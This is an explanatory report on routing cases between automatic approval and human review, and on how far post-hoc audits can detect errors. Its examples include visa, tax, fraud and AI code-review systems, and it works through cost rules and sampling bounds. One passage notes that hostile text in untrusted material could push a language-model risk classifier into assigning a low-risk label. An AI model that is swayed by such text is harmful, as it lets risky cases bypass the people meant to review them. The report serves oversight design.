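# Routing decisions by risk between human review and automatic approval, with audits afterwards

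## How a risk-tiered approval pipeline works

Risk-tiered approval is a method for deciding large numbers of similar requests, such as insurance claims, card payments, visa applications or prescription renewals. Software estimates the risk of each case, approves low-risk cases automatically and passes the rest to a human reviewer, who often sees the software's proposed answer. Staff later check a sample of the automatic approvals. German tax offices, Canada's immigration department and bank fraud teams use some version of this method.

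The usual reason for routing decisions by risk is to reduce workload. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) reports that its sorting system gets simple visitor-visa files through the eligibility check 87% faster. That figure doesn't measure accuracy. The other reason is to preserve reviewers' attention. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for people who build AI agents, warns that reviewers who must approve everything end up rubber-stamping it. This is plausible, but the guidance gives no measurements to support it.

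### One case, from intake to decision

IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the steps for a visitor record, the document that lets a visitor stay in Canada longer. The tool first identifies applications that might not need a full review by an officer, then sorts them by complexity. Complex applications go straight to an officer. The tool approves the eligibility of routine ones, meaning those that an officer would very likely have approved. A case's *risk tier* is the category, set before the decision, that determines whether a person must review it.

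Organisations assign applications to tiers in different ways. IRCC uses if-then rules. Officers wrote some of them, and machine learning on past files produced others, which lawyers, policy staff and officers then reviewed. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that German law has provided for fully automated tax assessment since January 2017, with officials checking the risky returns by hand. The German filter flags, for example, an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's. Fraud teams tend to use a score. In Deng's (2026) scheme, described in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a model gives each payment a number between 0 and 1. The system approves payments up to a lower threshold, blocks those at or above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to an analyst. The next section covers the theory of where to set the thresholds.

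Applicants have an incentive to seek the low-risk tier. AWS therefore advises against letting a language model alone set the tier when it is exposed to the same untrusted material as the request, because hostile text in that material could cause it to assign a low-risk label. Fixed rules should determine the final tier. IRCC keeps its rules internal to hinder fraud, so outsiders cannot evaluate them directly and depend on checks of the results.

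In this report, *auto-approval* means a favourable decision that takes effect without a person having looked at the case. The visitor-record tool does not auto-approve any cases. It makes a finding on eligibility, which an officer can overturn, and the officer still runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. By contrast, software decides eligibility, admissibility and final approval for some applications for Canada's electronic travel authorization, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

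Cases outside the low-risk tier go to *pre-decision review*, in which a person examines the case before the decision takes effect. In many pipelines, the reviewer sees a *pre-filled answer*, the model's proposed decision, before forming a view. This saves time when the answer is right, but it also encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or to miss what the machine missed, without checking enough. AWS asks builders to show reviewers the data sources, reasoning and likely consequences along with the proposed action, since a reviewer who sees only the proposal has little to review. It also recommends that the system usually block the action if no reviewer responds in time, since approving it would let a risky case through without review.

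### A running example

Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications a month (later sections reuse this invented example). Its software auto-approves 8,000 and sends the other 2,000, each with a pre-filled answer, to human reviewers. Auditors then pick 160 of the 8,000 at random for *post-hoc audit*, in which a person examines an auto-approved case after the decision has taken effect. The *audit rate*, the share of auto-approved cases that are audited, is 2%.

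Suppose that 80 of the 8,000 are *false approvals*: cases approved that a correct decision would have refused or changed, for instance by granting a smaller sum. The audit sample will contain one or two of them on average, and the auditors still have to recognise them. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer or auditor notices and corrects. If it is 50% here, the auditors will report no error at all in a good many months, although the office makes 80 every month. (The sampling arithmetic has its own section.)

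Now suppose that 200 of the 2,000 pre-filled answers are wrong. Reviewers correct 120 of them, a catch rate of 60%, but also change 30 answers that were right. Their *override rate*, the share of pre-filled answers they change, is 150 in 2,000, or 7.5%. A manager who knows only that figure cannot work out the catch rate. The reviewed cases now contain 110 errors, 80 that reviewers missed and 30 that they introduced. Some of these will be *false refusals*, cases refused that a correct decision would have approved. Because this office's software never refuses a case by itself, false refusals can arise only among reviewed cases, while false approvals can arise on both paths.

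Real figures have the same problem. US law requires the Social Security Administration to check at least half of the disability awards made by state agencies before they take effect. People make these awards, but the reviewer still starts from a finished approval. According to the agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, reviewers examined 317,921 awards in fiscal year 2023 and sent back 13,518 (4.3%). The agency expected about 5,438 awards (1.7% of those examined) to become denials, and concluded that some 98% were supportable. That conclusion holds only if the reviewers caught nearly all the wrong awards. If they caught half, the true share of wrong awards would be about twice as high.

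The agency also expects applicants to win many of these cases on appeal, leaving only about 3,100 of the 5,438 denied. In practice, the "correct decision" in the definitions above is therefore often whatever the last examiner concluded, so an error rate depends on who that examiner was.

### What an audit can set off

An office can reverse a false approval found by auditors only if it secured the legal power to do so beforehand. German tax offices can do this by issuing an assessment with a "review proviso", which lets them cancel or amend the assessment after a later audit, as long as the proviso stands. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, notes that businesses usually receive their assessments in this form. Other approvals cannot be reversed, such as one for a drug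 the patient has already taken.

Reversing the errors found in an audit also doesn't correct errors in the cases that weren't sampled. At a 2% audit rate, each error in the sample represents roughly fifty in the whole tier. Audit findings are therefore more useful for changing what the software may approve. In Deng's scheme, the organisation first sets a ceiling on the error rate among automatic approvals. Each period, it takes the random audit results that have come in, adds an allowance for the age of that evidence, and tests a fixed list of candidate thresholds. The new limit for auto-approval is the highest threshold at which the organisation can conclude, with the required confidence, that the error rate is under the ceiling. If no candidate passes, automatic approval switches off and analysts take the cases.

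Auditing has two drawbacks. It uses up analysts' hours that automation should save. Fraud also often emerges weeks later, through a customer's dispute or an investigation, so audits reflect somewhat earlier conditions. Deng proves that audits cannot guarantee the present error rate unless the organisation also assumes a limit on how fast that rate can change.

An office can suspend automation for some rules and keep it for others. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, works through a hypothetical audit that withdraws automation from individual rules. Of the 20,181 kidneys that the rules had originally resolved, 17,471 (86.6%) stayed eligible for automation. Nearly all of the other 2,710 dropped out because no usable rule was left for them. In the running example, suspending all automatic approval would raise the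 number of files people review each month from 2,160 to 10,000. An office with no plan for that load will probably be slow to act when its auditors find problems.

Besides audit findings, a changed model, a jump in overrides or a run of complaints can be a reason to step up human review, according to the programme manager Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*. Arthurs also describes how audit rates fall when an insurer's output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 but the review team stays the same size, so that a 10% sample becomes 5%. Reviewers then correct a smaller share of individual mistakes. However, they read 250 files a week instead of 100, and the number of files matters far more than the percentage for estimating an error rate.

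A random sample is of little use, whatever its size, if reviewers don't check the cases thoroughly. German law requires tax offices to select some returns at random for a comprehensive check by an official, partly to test the risk filter. These checks take place before the assessment goes out, so they are not strictly post-hoc audits. Rhineland-Palatinate set the share at 3% and later at 2%. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) reports that the state's audit court re-examined 488 of these assessments and found faults in 293, or 60%. Officials had checked the random cases no more thoroughly than the ordinary ones, and had made inquiries into the facts in only one case in five. The 60% includes files where an official only failed to clear up a doubtful point, so it is not a rate of wrong tax bills. The tax administration replied that most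 of the files predated new training. Still, the people who maintain the filter nationwide were relying on data from checks like these. Bavaria's auditors made the same complaint for years, and ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) records that they were largely satisfied only after the finance ministry reported its own round of conferences and training in November 2024.

### Why appeals and launch tests cannot replace audits

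Complaints rarely expose false approvals. In their report on quality assurance for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray point out that the law often lets only people who were denied a benefit appeal, so hardly anyone reviews a grant. Even among refusals, the people who appeal are those with the money, representation or prospects to do so. The report cites one study in which cases that nobody appealed had about the same error rate as cases overall, so the absence of an appeal is poor evidence that a decision was right.

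ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a recommendation based on that report, advises agencies not to judge quality by appeals alone. It also compares ways of choosing cases for review. Random sampling suits large caseloads, but reviewers spend much of their time on files with nothing wrong. Targeted selection finds more of the problems an agency already knows about but may miss others. Missing those problems is a serious drawback for auto-approved cases, because the files that a faulty risk score wrongly approves will look safe.

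According to IRCC's *Using technology responsibly*, the department tests every tool before launch and keeps monitoring its results afterwards. The launch test is narrower because it runs on past cases, and both applicants and fraudsters may behave differently once the tool is live. Using past decisions as the answer key has another limit. IRCC describes its routine reviews as checking that results are consistent with applications that officers reviewed in full. This measures agreement with officers, so if officers have been approving a certain kind of bad application for years, a tool that copies them will pass.

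### Why approvals are easier to automate than refusals

None of IRCC's systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal to an officer, according to IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026), a briefing note for the minister. The case for this rule is fairly strong, because a refusal takes something from an identifiable person, who may be owed reasons and a hearing, while an approval gives applicants what they asked for. Most routine applications would succeed anyway, so automation speeds up the answer but seldom changes it. The software can pass uncertain cases to a person, and the applicant loses only time. Fraud control is the main exception among the systems described here. Deng's scheme automatically blocks payments as well as approving them, with a separate limit for each kind of error.

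An officer who knows that the software did not approve a file may hold that against the applicant. IRCC trains its officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, and it does not pass the output of a separate fraud-pattern tool directly to the officers who decide individual applications. The note gives no figures on whether the training works.

A deeper problem is that people outside the organisation often bear the loss from a mistaken approval, whereas the reasoning assumes that the organisation bears it and can look after itself. A patient whose prescription should not have been renewed may come to harm without connecting it to the approval, which is a risk in Utah's pilot of automated renewals. An insurance claim paid in error comes out of the premiums of other policyholders, who will never hear of it. Nobody complains in such cases, because the person who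 received the approval wanted it and the person harmed doesn't know it was the cause. The lack of complaints makes auto-approval uncontroversial, but it also removes the signal that would otherwise show when approvals are going wrong.

### What the evidence has to answer

The safety of such a pipeline depends on three things that its flow chart doesn't show. The first is whether the software sends the right cases to people. In the running example, this depends on how many of the 8,000 auto-approved cases should have been among the 2,000 sent to reviewers. The second is whether the audits would catch a failure in auto-approval, given that auditors check 160 files a month and miss some problems. The third is whether reviewers correct the wrong answers they are shown or mostly confirm them.

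An auditor who opens an auto-approved file sees the software's answer already there, as a human reviewer does. If people tend to go along with such answers, the audit will understate the software's errors for the same reason that human review lets them through.

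## Theory: which cases should go to a person

An office that sends its risky cases to people has to define risk. Risk can mean the probability that approving a case would be a mistake, the harm such a mistake would do, the model's uncertainty about its answer, or how little the case resembles the model's training data.

A case is often high on one of these and low on another. A claim for 30 euros with a smudged receipt may well be wrong, but a mistake would do little harm. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has taken the same dose for years is probably right, but a mistake could kill the patient. Approving an applicant who sends in a well-forged payslip is almost certainly wrong, even though the model's uncertainty is low. A claim for a treatment that came on the market last month is unfamiliar but may be easy to decide.

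*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, separates ambiguous cases from novel ones. A case is ambiguous if the model cannot work out the right answer from the information it has, for instance because the file lacks a deciding fact. More training data often doesn't help with these cases. A case is novel if the training data contain nothing much like it. A filter can measure novelty before the model runs, by comparing the case with the training data, whereas a check for ambiguity has to use the model's output. An office that routes cases only by the model's confidence therefore has no dedicated check for novel ones.

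### When a review is worth its cost

The simplest rule combines the probability of error with the size of the harm. Let *p* be the probability that approving a case would be a mistake, *L* the loss from that false approval, *c* the cost of a review and *s* the reviewer's catch rate. Approving the case without review costs *p* × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L* for the mistakes that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore the cheaper option when

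*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*s* × *L*).

Suppose a review costs 10, a false approval costs 1,000 and reviewers catch 60% of wrong approvals. Review is then worthwhile for any case with an error probability above 10/600, or 1.7%. If reviewers catch only 30%, the threshold doubles to 3.3%. (A later section covers experiments that measured catch rates.) An office with poor reviewers should send them fewer cases, because each review prevents less loss on average. It also loses more overall, because it approves cases with error probabilities of 2% or 3% that would be worth checking if its reviewers were better.

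The rule applies to individual cases, and a tier's average can hide a group that deserves review. In the running example, 80 of the 8,000 auto-approved cases are false approvals, a rate of 1%. Reviewing all 8,000 would cost 80,000 and prevent only 48,000 in losses. But if 1,000 of those cases contain 40 of the errors, reviewing just that group would cost 10,000 and prevent 24,000 in losses.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Let *f* be the probability that a reviewer turns a correct approval into a false refusal, and *M* the resulting loss. Review is then worthwhile only when *p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*. Reviewers in the running example changed 30 of the 1,800 correct pre-filled answers, or 1.7%. If each change was a false refusal costing 600, the threshold for *p* rises from 1.7% to 3.3% at a catch rate of 60%, and from 3.3% to 6.5% at a catch rate of 30%.

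*L* is probably the hardest number to choose. It is lower if the office can reverse an approval and higher if the office counts losses to other people, so an office that counts only its own losses will approve too many cases automatically.

### The reject option

The idea of declining to answer is much older than current AI. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may "reject" a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes-or-no questions. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty *d*, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *d*, answers no when it is below *d*, and rejects everything in between. With *d* = 0.2, it answers yes at any probability above 80%,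 whether 88% or 96%.

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. It matches the cost rule above if the reviewer makes no errors. If a review costs 10 and an error costs 1,000, *d* is 0.01, so the software approves a case only when its estimated probability that approval is right is above 99%. An office that never issues automatic refusals uses only the upper cut-off and sends all other cases to people.

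Chow also worked out how many errors each extra rejection avoids. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the result, the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. Sending more cases to review therefore brings diminishing returns. If the office has already sent reviewers every case with an error probability above 5%, the next hundred cases it sends would otherwise have contained about five errors. At a threshold of 1%, the next hundred would have contained about one.

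### Choosing a point on the curve

Few organisations can put a price on an error, so later work often leaves prices out. In *selective classification*, the designer considers coverage (the share of cases the software decides) and the error rate among those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers both. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on this curve. The designer can cap the error rate and automate as many cases as the cap allows, or fix the share of cases to automate and minimise the error rate.

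Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, capped the error rate. They sorted about 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, by the model's confidence. They then searched for the threshold that automated the most images while keeping the error rate, with 99.9% confidence, under a chosen cap. In a test on about 5,000 other images, the model classified 78.6% of them with a 1% cap and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% cap, it classified 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

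Moving from the stricter cap to the looser one adds about 870 images and nearly 200 errors, an error rate of about 23% among the added images. The average for the whole tier, 4.9%, hides how high that rate is. Under the cost rule, a manager should check the error rate among the added images before widening automation.

The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same source as the labelled ones, which is hard to assume when applicants adapt to the system. Deng's scheme is one attempt to address this problem. The section on tests of whole pipelines further discusses how an office can certify a threshold.

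### Modelling the reviewer's errors as well

A case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for a person. Madras and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with *learning to defer*, in which the system learns where people go wrong as well as where the model does. Mozannar and Sontag gave it a sound training method in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes how it works. The model has one output for each possible answer and another for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer, and also raises "defer" when the human expert was right. If "defer" is the highest output on a new case, the case goes to the expert.

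The ideal version of this rule defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Suppose the model's answer has an 80% chance of being right and reviewers get 70% of such files right. Chow's rule with *d* = 0.1 would send the file to a person, but learning to defer would leave it with the software. Conversely, learning to defer would send a person a file where the model has a 97% chance of being right and the reviewer 99%. In this basic form the rule ignores the cost of the reviewer's time, so it defers however small the gain in accuracy. An office would have to add *c* back in.

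In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) assumed from the start that reviewers had a fixed amount of time. The designer chooses which cases the algorithm handles alone and divides all the reviewers' time among the rest, so automating an easy case frees a doctor to give a second opinion on a hard one. They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for eye damage caused by diabetes. One neural network made the diagnosis, and two more predicted how likely the doctors and the algorithm were to be wrong on each image. The algorithm handled the images where its predicted advantage over the doctors was greatest.

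Individual doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, the algorithm alone had a rate of about 4%, and the best division of cases between them brought it down to about 3.5%. Doctors were still worth using even though the algorithm was better on average, because they were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images. Ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone identified a group, 35% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors. Using separate error predictors raised that share to 44%. This is good evidence that a sizeable safe tier can exist, though the test set was small and the algorithm could still make errors on similar cases outside it.

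The gain to 3.5% relies on grades that doctors gave without seeing the algorithm's answer. Raghu and colleagues say it is hard to model in advance how doctors would use that answer if they had it. When reviewers see pre-filled answers, their errors may no longer be independent of the software's. In that case, a deferral rule trained on independent decisions will overestimate the reviewers' accuracy.

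### Limited hours, new systems and tired reviewers

Most offices have a fixed number of reviewers rather than paying per review. An office with time for 2,000 reviews a month should rank cases by *p* × *s* × *L* and work down the list until the time runs out. If some cases take longer than others, it should rank them by that value per hour of review. The threshold for review then depends on the workload. If applications double and staffing doesn't, some cases that would have been reviewed last month will be approved without review.

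Some research on "budgeted" deferral reduces the expert queries needed to train a system, but not the reviews needed once it is running. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that queries at most one expert about each training case, whereas standard methods query every available expert. It matched the standard accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. Work by Zhang and others (2026) is closer to an office's problem. Mou and colleagues describe it as modelling how a reviewer's accuracy depends on their workload so far, under a limit on how the cases are split.

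*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies software that starts with no labelled cases and must either pay an expert for each answer or guess. If it guesses, it never learns whether it was right. The paper's cautious method treats each case as a point in space and, for every possible answer, tracks the region enclosed by the points that the expert has given that answer. A new case inside one of these regions gets the region's answer automatically, and any other case goes to the expert. The method never guesses wrongly, provided that the expert is always right and the true regions have no dents or holes. Real files will break both conditions, but automating only between known cases is still a sensible default for unfamiliar files. The method can be expensive when each case has many features, because the number of cases needed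 to learn the regions grows exponentially with the number of features, so the paper adds a version with an adjustable threshold that guesses more freely.

Reviewers' skill also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the cost rule, this means *f* rose by 11 percentage points within hours. Their system uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions to choose which cases to defer, so that fewer go to someone whose accuracy is slipping. It beat ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the reviewers were simulated. To use it, an office would also need to find out quickly whether its reviewers had been right, and few offices check reviewed cases promptly.

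### Scores and fixed rules

A score can take many details into account at once, and staff can adjust it. Fixed rules, such as "no claim above 5,000 without a person" or "no controlled drugs", are cruder. They send many harmless cases to reviewers, and applicants who know a limit can split a request to stay below it. But anyone can check whether the software followed a fixed rule, and persuasive wording in a document cannot change how the rule applies.

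The cost rule also gives a reason for value limits. Suppose the office doesn't trust any error probability below 0.1%, because it has never had enough evidence to confirm one. With *c* = 10 and *s* = 0.6, review at that probability is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds about 16,700. Cases above that amount should go to a person however good their score, so that the office doesn't rely on the score where a mistake in it would cost the most.

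Software companies now combine scores and rules to approve changes to their own code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's system, RADAR, in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Meta built it because AI tools were producing code faster than engineers could review it. The number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year. RADAR first applies fixed exclusions. For example, code covered by financial-reporting law and published open-source code always go to a person. An automated source of changes built on one of Meta's standard AI prompts also needs a record free of production incidents (failures in the live service) over the past 60 days.

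Each change then gets a risk score. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify. For AI-written changes, the threshold is usually the safest 20%, rising to 50% for sources with a strong record. A language model then reads the code. To pass, the model must classify every edit as a safe type, such as removing unused code, and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a human reviewer. Changes by people that pass can go live immediately and be reviewed by a person afterwards. That later review can be waived if the change also passes a stricter check.

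These percentages set the share of code that qualifies, regardless of how risky it is. If all of Meta's code became riskier, the safest 50% would too, but the same share would still pass unless engineers recalibrated the threshold.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These rates are reassuring about the tier as a whole, but they are little evidence about the effect of skipping human review, because RADAR selects changes for being safe. Sorting alone can produce a large gap. In one example setting from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before any review.

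Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* offers a closer comparison, between reviewed and unreviewed changes with the same risk label. At Vercel, a web-hosting company, a language model labels each change high-risk or low-risk. Under two fixed rules, changes to 100 or more files or to protected parts of the code always need human review, whatever the label. Engineers reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people did review. However, engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and reversals count only the faults that someone noticed. The one change that caused an incident and had to be rolled back was labelled high-risk and correctly sent to a person, who missed the fault and approved it.

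Fixed rules can also change what people submit. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the customer-service software company's AI reviewer approves over 19% of code changes without a person but won't approve large ones, which encourages engineers to submit smaller changes. This helps in software because small changes are easier to check and undo, but in insurance the same incentive would lead people to split large claims into smaller ones.

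### Confident errors

The most serious weakness of risk-based routing is that a wrong answer with a high confidence score is approved without human review. In Meta's example setting, 40% of the changes that cause incidents are among the 90% that the score doesn't flag.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which model to buy. Suppose the office in the running example is choosing between two models for its 10,000 cases. With either model, it sends the 2,000 least confident answers to reviewers, who catch 60% of the errors among them. Model A makes 500 errors, 450 of them in those 2,000 cases. Reviewers miss 180, and another 50 are auto-approved, which leaves 230. Model B makes only 300 errors, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so 240 of them are auto-approved. Reviewers miss 24 of the other 60, which leaves 264. Model A leaves fewer errors despite being less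 accurate, and its advantage grows as the reviewers improve.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence in its predictions. When it classified only the 60% of images with the highest confidence, its error rate was 10% under one measure and more than 20% under the other.

A good ranking is enough to draw the risk-coverage curve. The cost rule also needs *calibration*, because it compares *p* with a fixed number such as 1.7%. Calibration means that of all the cases given an error probability of 2%, about 2% are wrong. Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks are known for poor calibration, and they had to correct for it before comparing the algorithm with doctors. Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that real systems usually lack them. Fumera and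 colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that the rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. An office could, for example, set one threshold for new applicants and another for renewals, each based on that group's record of errors.

Even good calibration doesn't help when a fact is missing from the file. For example, a patient may get a second, dangerous drug from another clinic, and the renewal request won't mention it. The request looks like thousands of safe ones. If 1% of such requests have a hidden problem, an error probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, and the software will still approve this one. A novelty filter won't stop it either, because the request isn't unusual. Vercel's classifier has a related weakness. It labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code.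 Although the company tuned it to prefer false alarms, it gives that label to 7% to 8% of the changes that affect data integrity or security.

The office can make some gaps visible by requiring certain fields and sending any file that lacks them to a person. This helps only if the person can get the missing information. A reviewer who reads the same incomplete file as the software has a catch rate near zero for this kind of error, so the cost rule rarely justifies that review, though it might justify a phone call to the patient.

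## Theory: what error rates an audit sample can detect

In the running example, auditors open 160 of the 8,000 auto-approved files each month. If they pick the 160 at random, they can estimate an upper limit on how many errors the other 7,840 are likely to contain. This limit is fairly loose, and allowing for the auditors' own mistakes makes it looser.

Files that went to pre-decision review cannot reveal the error rate among auto-approved files, however many were reviewed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for filters that choose which documents a person will read, where a relevant document that the filter leaves out corresponds to a false approval. Two offices could have identical reviewed files even if every auto-approved file were correct in one office and wrong in the other. Any method that uses only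 reviewed files would give both offices the same answer. This is an extreme case of selective labels, and the only remedy is to check some of the auto-approved files.

### What a clean sample rules out

Assume for now that auditors recognise every false approval they open. If a share *p* of the tier is wrong, a randomly chosen file is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such files are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

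1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 160, the probability that the sample contains at least one false approval is 80%. In about one month out of five, the sample will contain none, even though the office made 80 false approvals that month.

The same formula gives the *detectable error rate*, the lowest true error rate that a given audit sample would reveal with a stated probability. Setting that probability to 95% and solving for *p* gives

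1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 160 audits, the lowest error rate that the sample has a 95% chance of detecting is 1.9%. This is also the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean audit, because a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at any higher rate. In a tier of 8,000 files, 1.9% means about 148 false approvals, so an office with a clean audit cannot rule out almost twice as many errors as the 80 in the example.

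The bound is approximately 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications so far. They credit it to Hanley and advise using it for samples above 30. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can say only that the complication rate is probably below 3%.

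The table shows how many audits an office needs, all of them clean, to rule out a given error rate with 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | False approvals in a tier of 8,000 | Clean audits needed | Time at 160 audits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 59 | under a month |
| 2% | 160 | 149 | under a month |
| 1% | 80 | 299 | about 2 months |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2,995 | about 19 months |

Ruling out an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many audits. The last row also assumes that the error rate stays the same for 19 months. If the system has changed during that time, old audits may be weak evidence of its current error rate.

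### The number audited and the percentage audited

The size of the tier doesn't appear in either formula. An office that audits 160 of 800,000 files has an audit rate of 0.02%, a hundredth of the rate in the running example, yet a clean sample gives it the same bound of 1.9%. An office that audits 10% of 800 files opens only 80, and a clean sample gives it a bound of 3.7%.

The formulas assume that the sample is a small part of the tier. Auditors don't open the same file twice, so each clean file leaves fewer files that could contain an error. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, to find the largest number of errors the tier could contain while a clean sample still has at least a 5% chance. For a sample of 160 from 8,000 files, that number is 146 instead of 148. For 80 from 800 files, the bound falls from 3.7% to 3.4%.

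The usual *finite-population correction* multiplies the margin of error for an estimated rate by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the size of the tier. The factor is 0.99 at a 2% audit rate and 0.71 at a 50% audit rate, so most offices can ignore it.

The percentage audited does matter for limiting the number of errors instead of the rate. After a clean audit of 2% of a large tier, the upper bound on false approvals is about 150 (3 divided by 0.02), whether the tier holds 8,000 files or 800,000. The insurer described earlier changed its weekly sample from 100 of 1,000 decisions to 250 of 5,000. After a clean week, this change lowers the upper bound on its error rate from 3.0% to 1.2%, but raises the upper bound on its number of wrong decisions from about 30 to about 60.

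Choosing files more cleverly won't reduce the required number of audits much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to rule out *m* or more errors among *N* files, any valid audit needs a number of checks proportional to *N*/*m*, even when there are no errors and the auditor uses earlier results to choose each file. To rule out 8 or more errors among 8,000 files with 95% confidence, and to succeed 95% of the time when the tier has no errors, every method needs at least 900 audits on average, so 160 can't be enough. A simple random sample needs about 2,500. (The table's figure of 2,995 is higher because it leaves out the finite-population adjustment.)

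### When auditors find errors

The bound for a clean sample is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound. If auditors find *k* errors in *n* files, the 95% upper bound is the highest error rate at which a sample of that size would still have at least a 5% chance of containing *k* errors or fewer. For 160 audits, the bounds are:

| Errors found in 160 audits | Share of the sample | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
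|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 4.8% |

Each error found adds about one percentage point to the upper bound. The matching lower bound for a single error is 0.03%. One error in 160 is therefore compatible with a tier that contains as few as three false approvals or more than 200. Statisticians call these bounds exact because they are calculated from binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. They tend to be wider than necessary, so the real confidence is often a little above 95%.

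Factories use a similar practice called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector accepts a batch if a sample contains no more than a fixed number of defects. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that requiring a clean audit is acceptance sampling with that number set at zero. Such a plan often fails offices whose error rates are well within the limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and an office must produce 149 clean audits. If its true error rate is 1%, it will pass only 22% of the time. A plan that permits three errors in 386 audits is equally likely to fail an office at the 2% limit, but passes an office at 1% about 46% of the time. Managers who set a zero-error target without calculating this will probably investigate many months in which nothing unusual happened.

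An office must also settle its rules before it looks at the audit results. If staff use the errors they found to rewrite the filter, the audited files can't show that the new filter works, because staff designed it to catch those errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a fresh sample after every redesign. In the running example, an office that redesigns its filter every month never has more than 160 usable audits, so its bound never falls below 1.9%.

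### Noticing that the error rate has changed

Suppose the office knows from long experience that 0.5% of its automatic approvals are wrong, and wants to notice if the rate doubles to 1%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of raising the alarm when the rate has doubled (80% *power*). The standard approximation for the number of audits is

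*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. The constants come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 1,600 audits, or ten months' work. In those ten months the office will have made 400 more false approvals than it would have at the old rate.

Showing that a repair has cut the error rate from 1% to 0.5% takes longer, about 2,000 audits, because errors are more common at the starting rate, so the count varies more. If the office also has to estimate its old rate from audits, it needs about 3,700 audits from before the change and another 3,700 from after it, which is nearly two years of auditing on each side.

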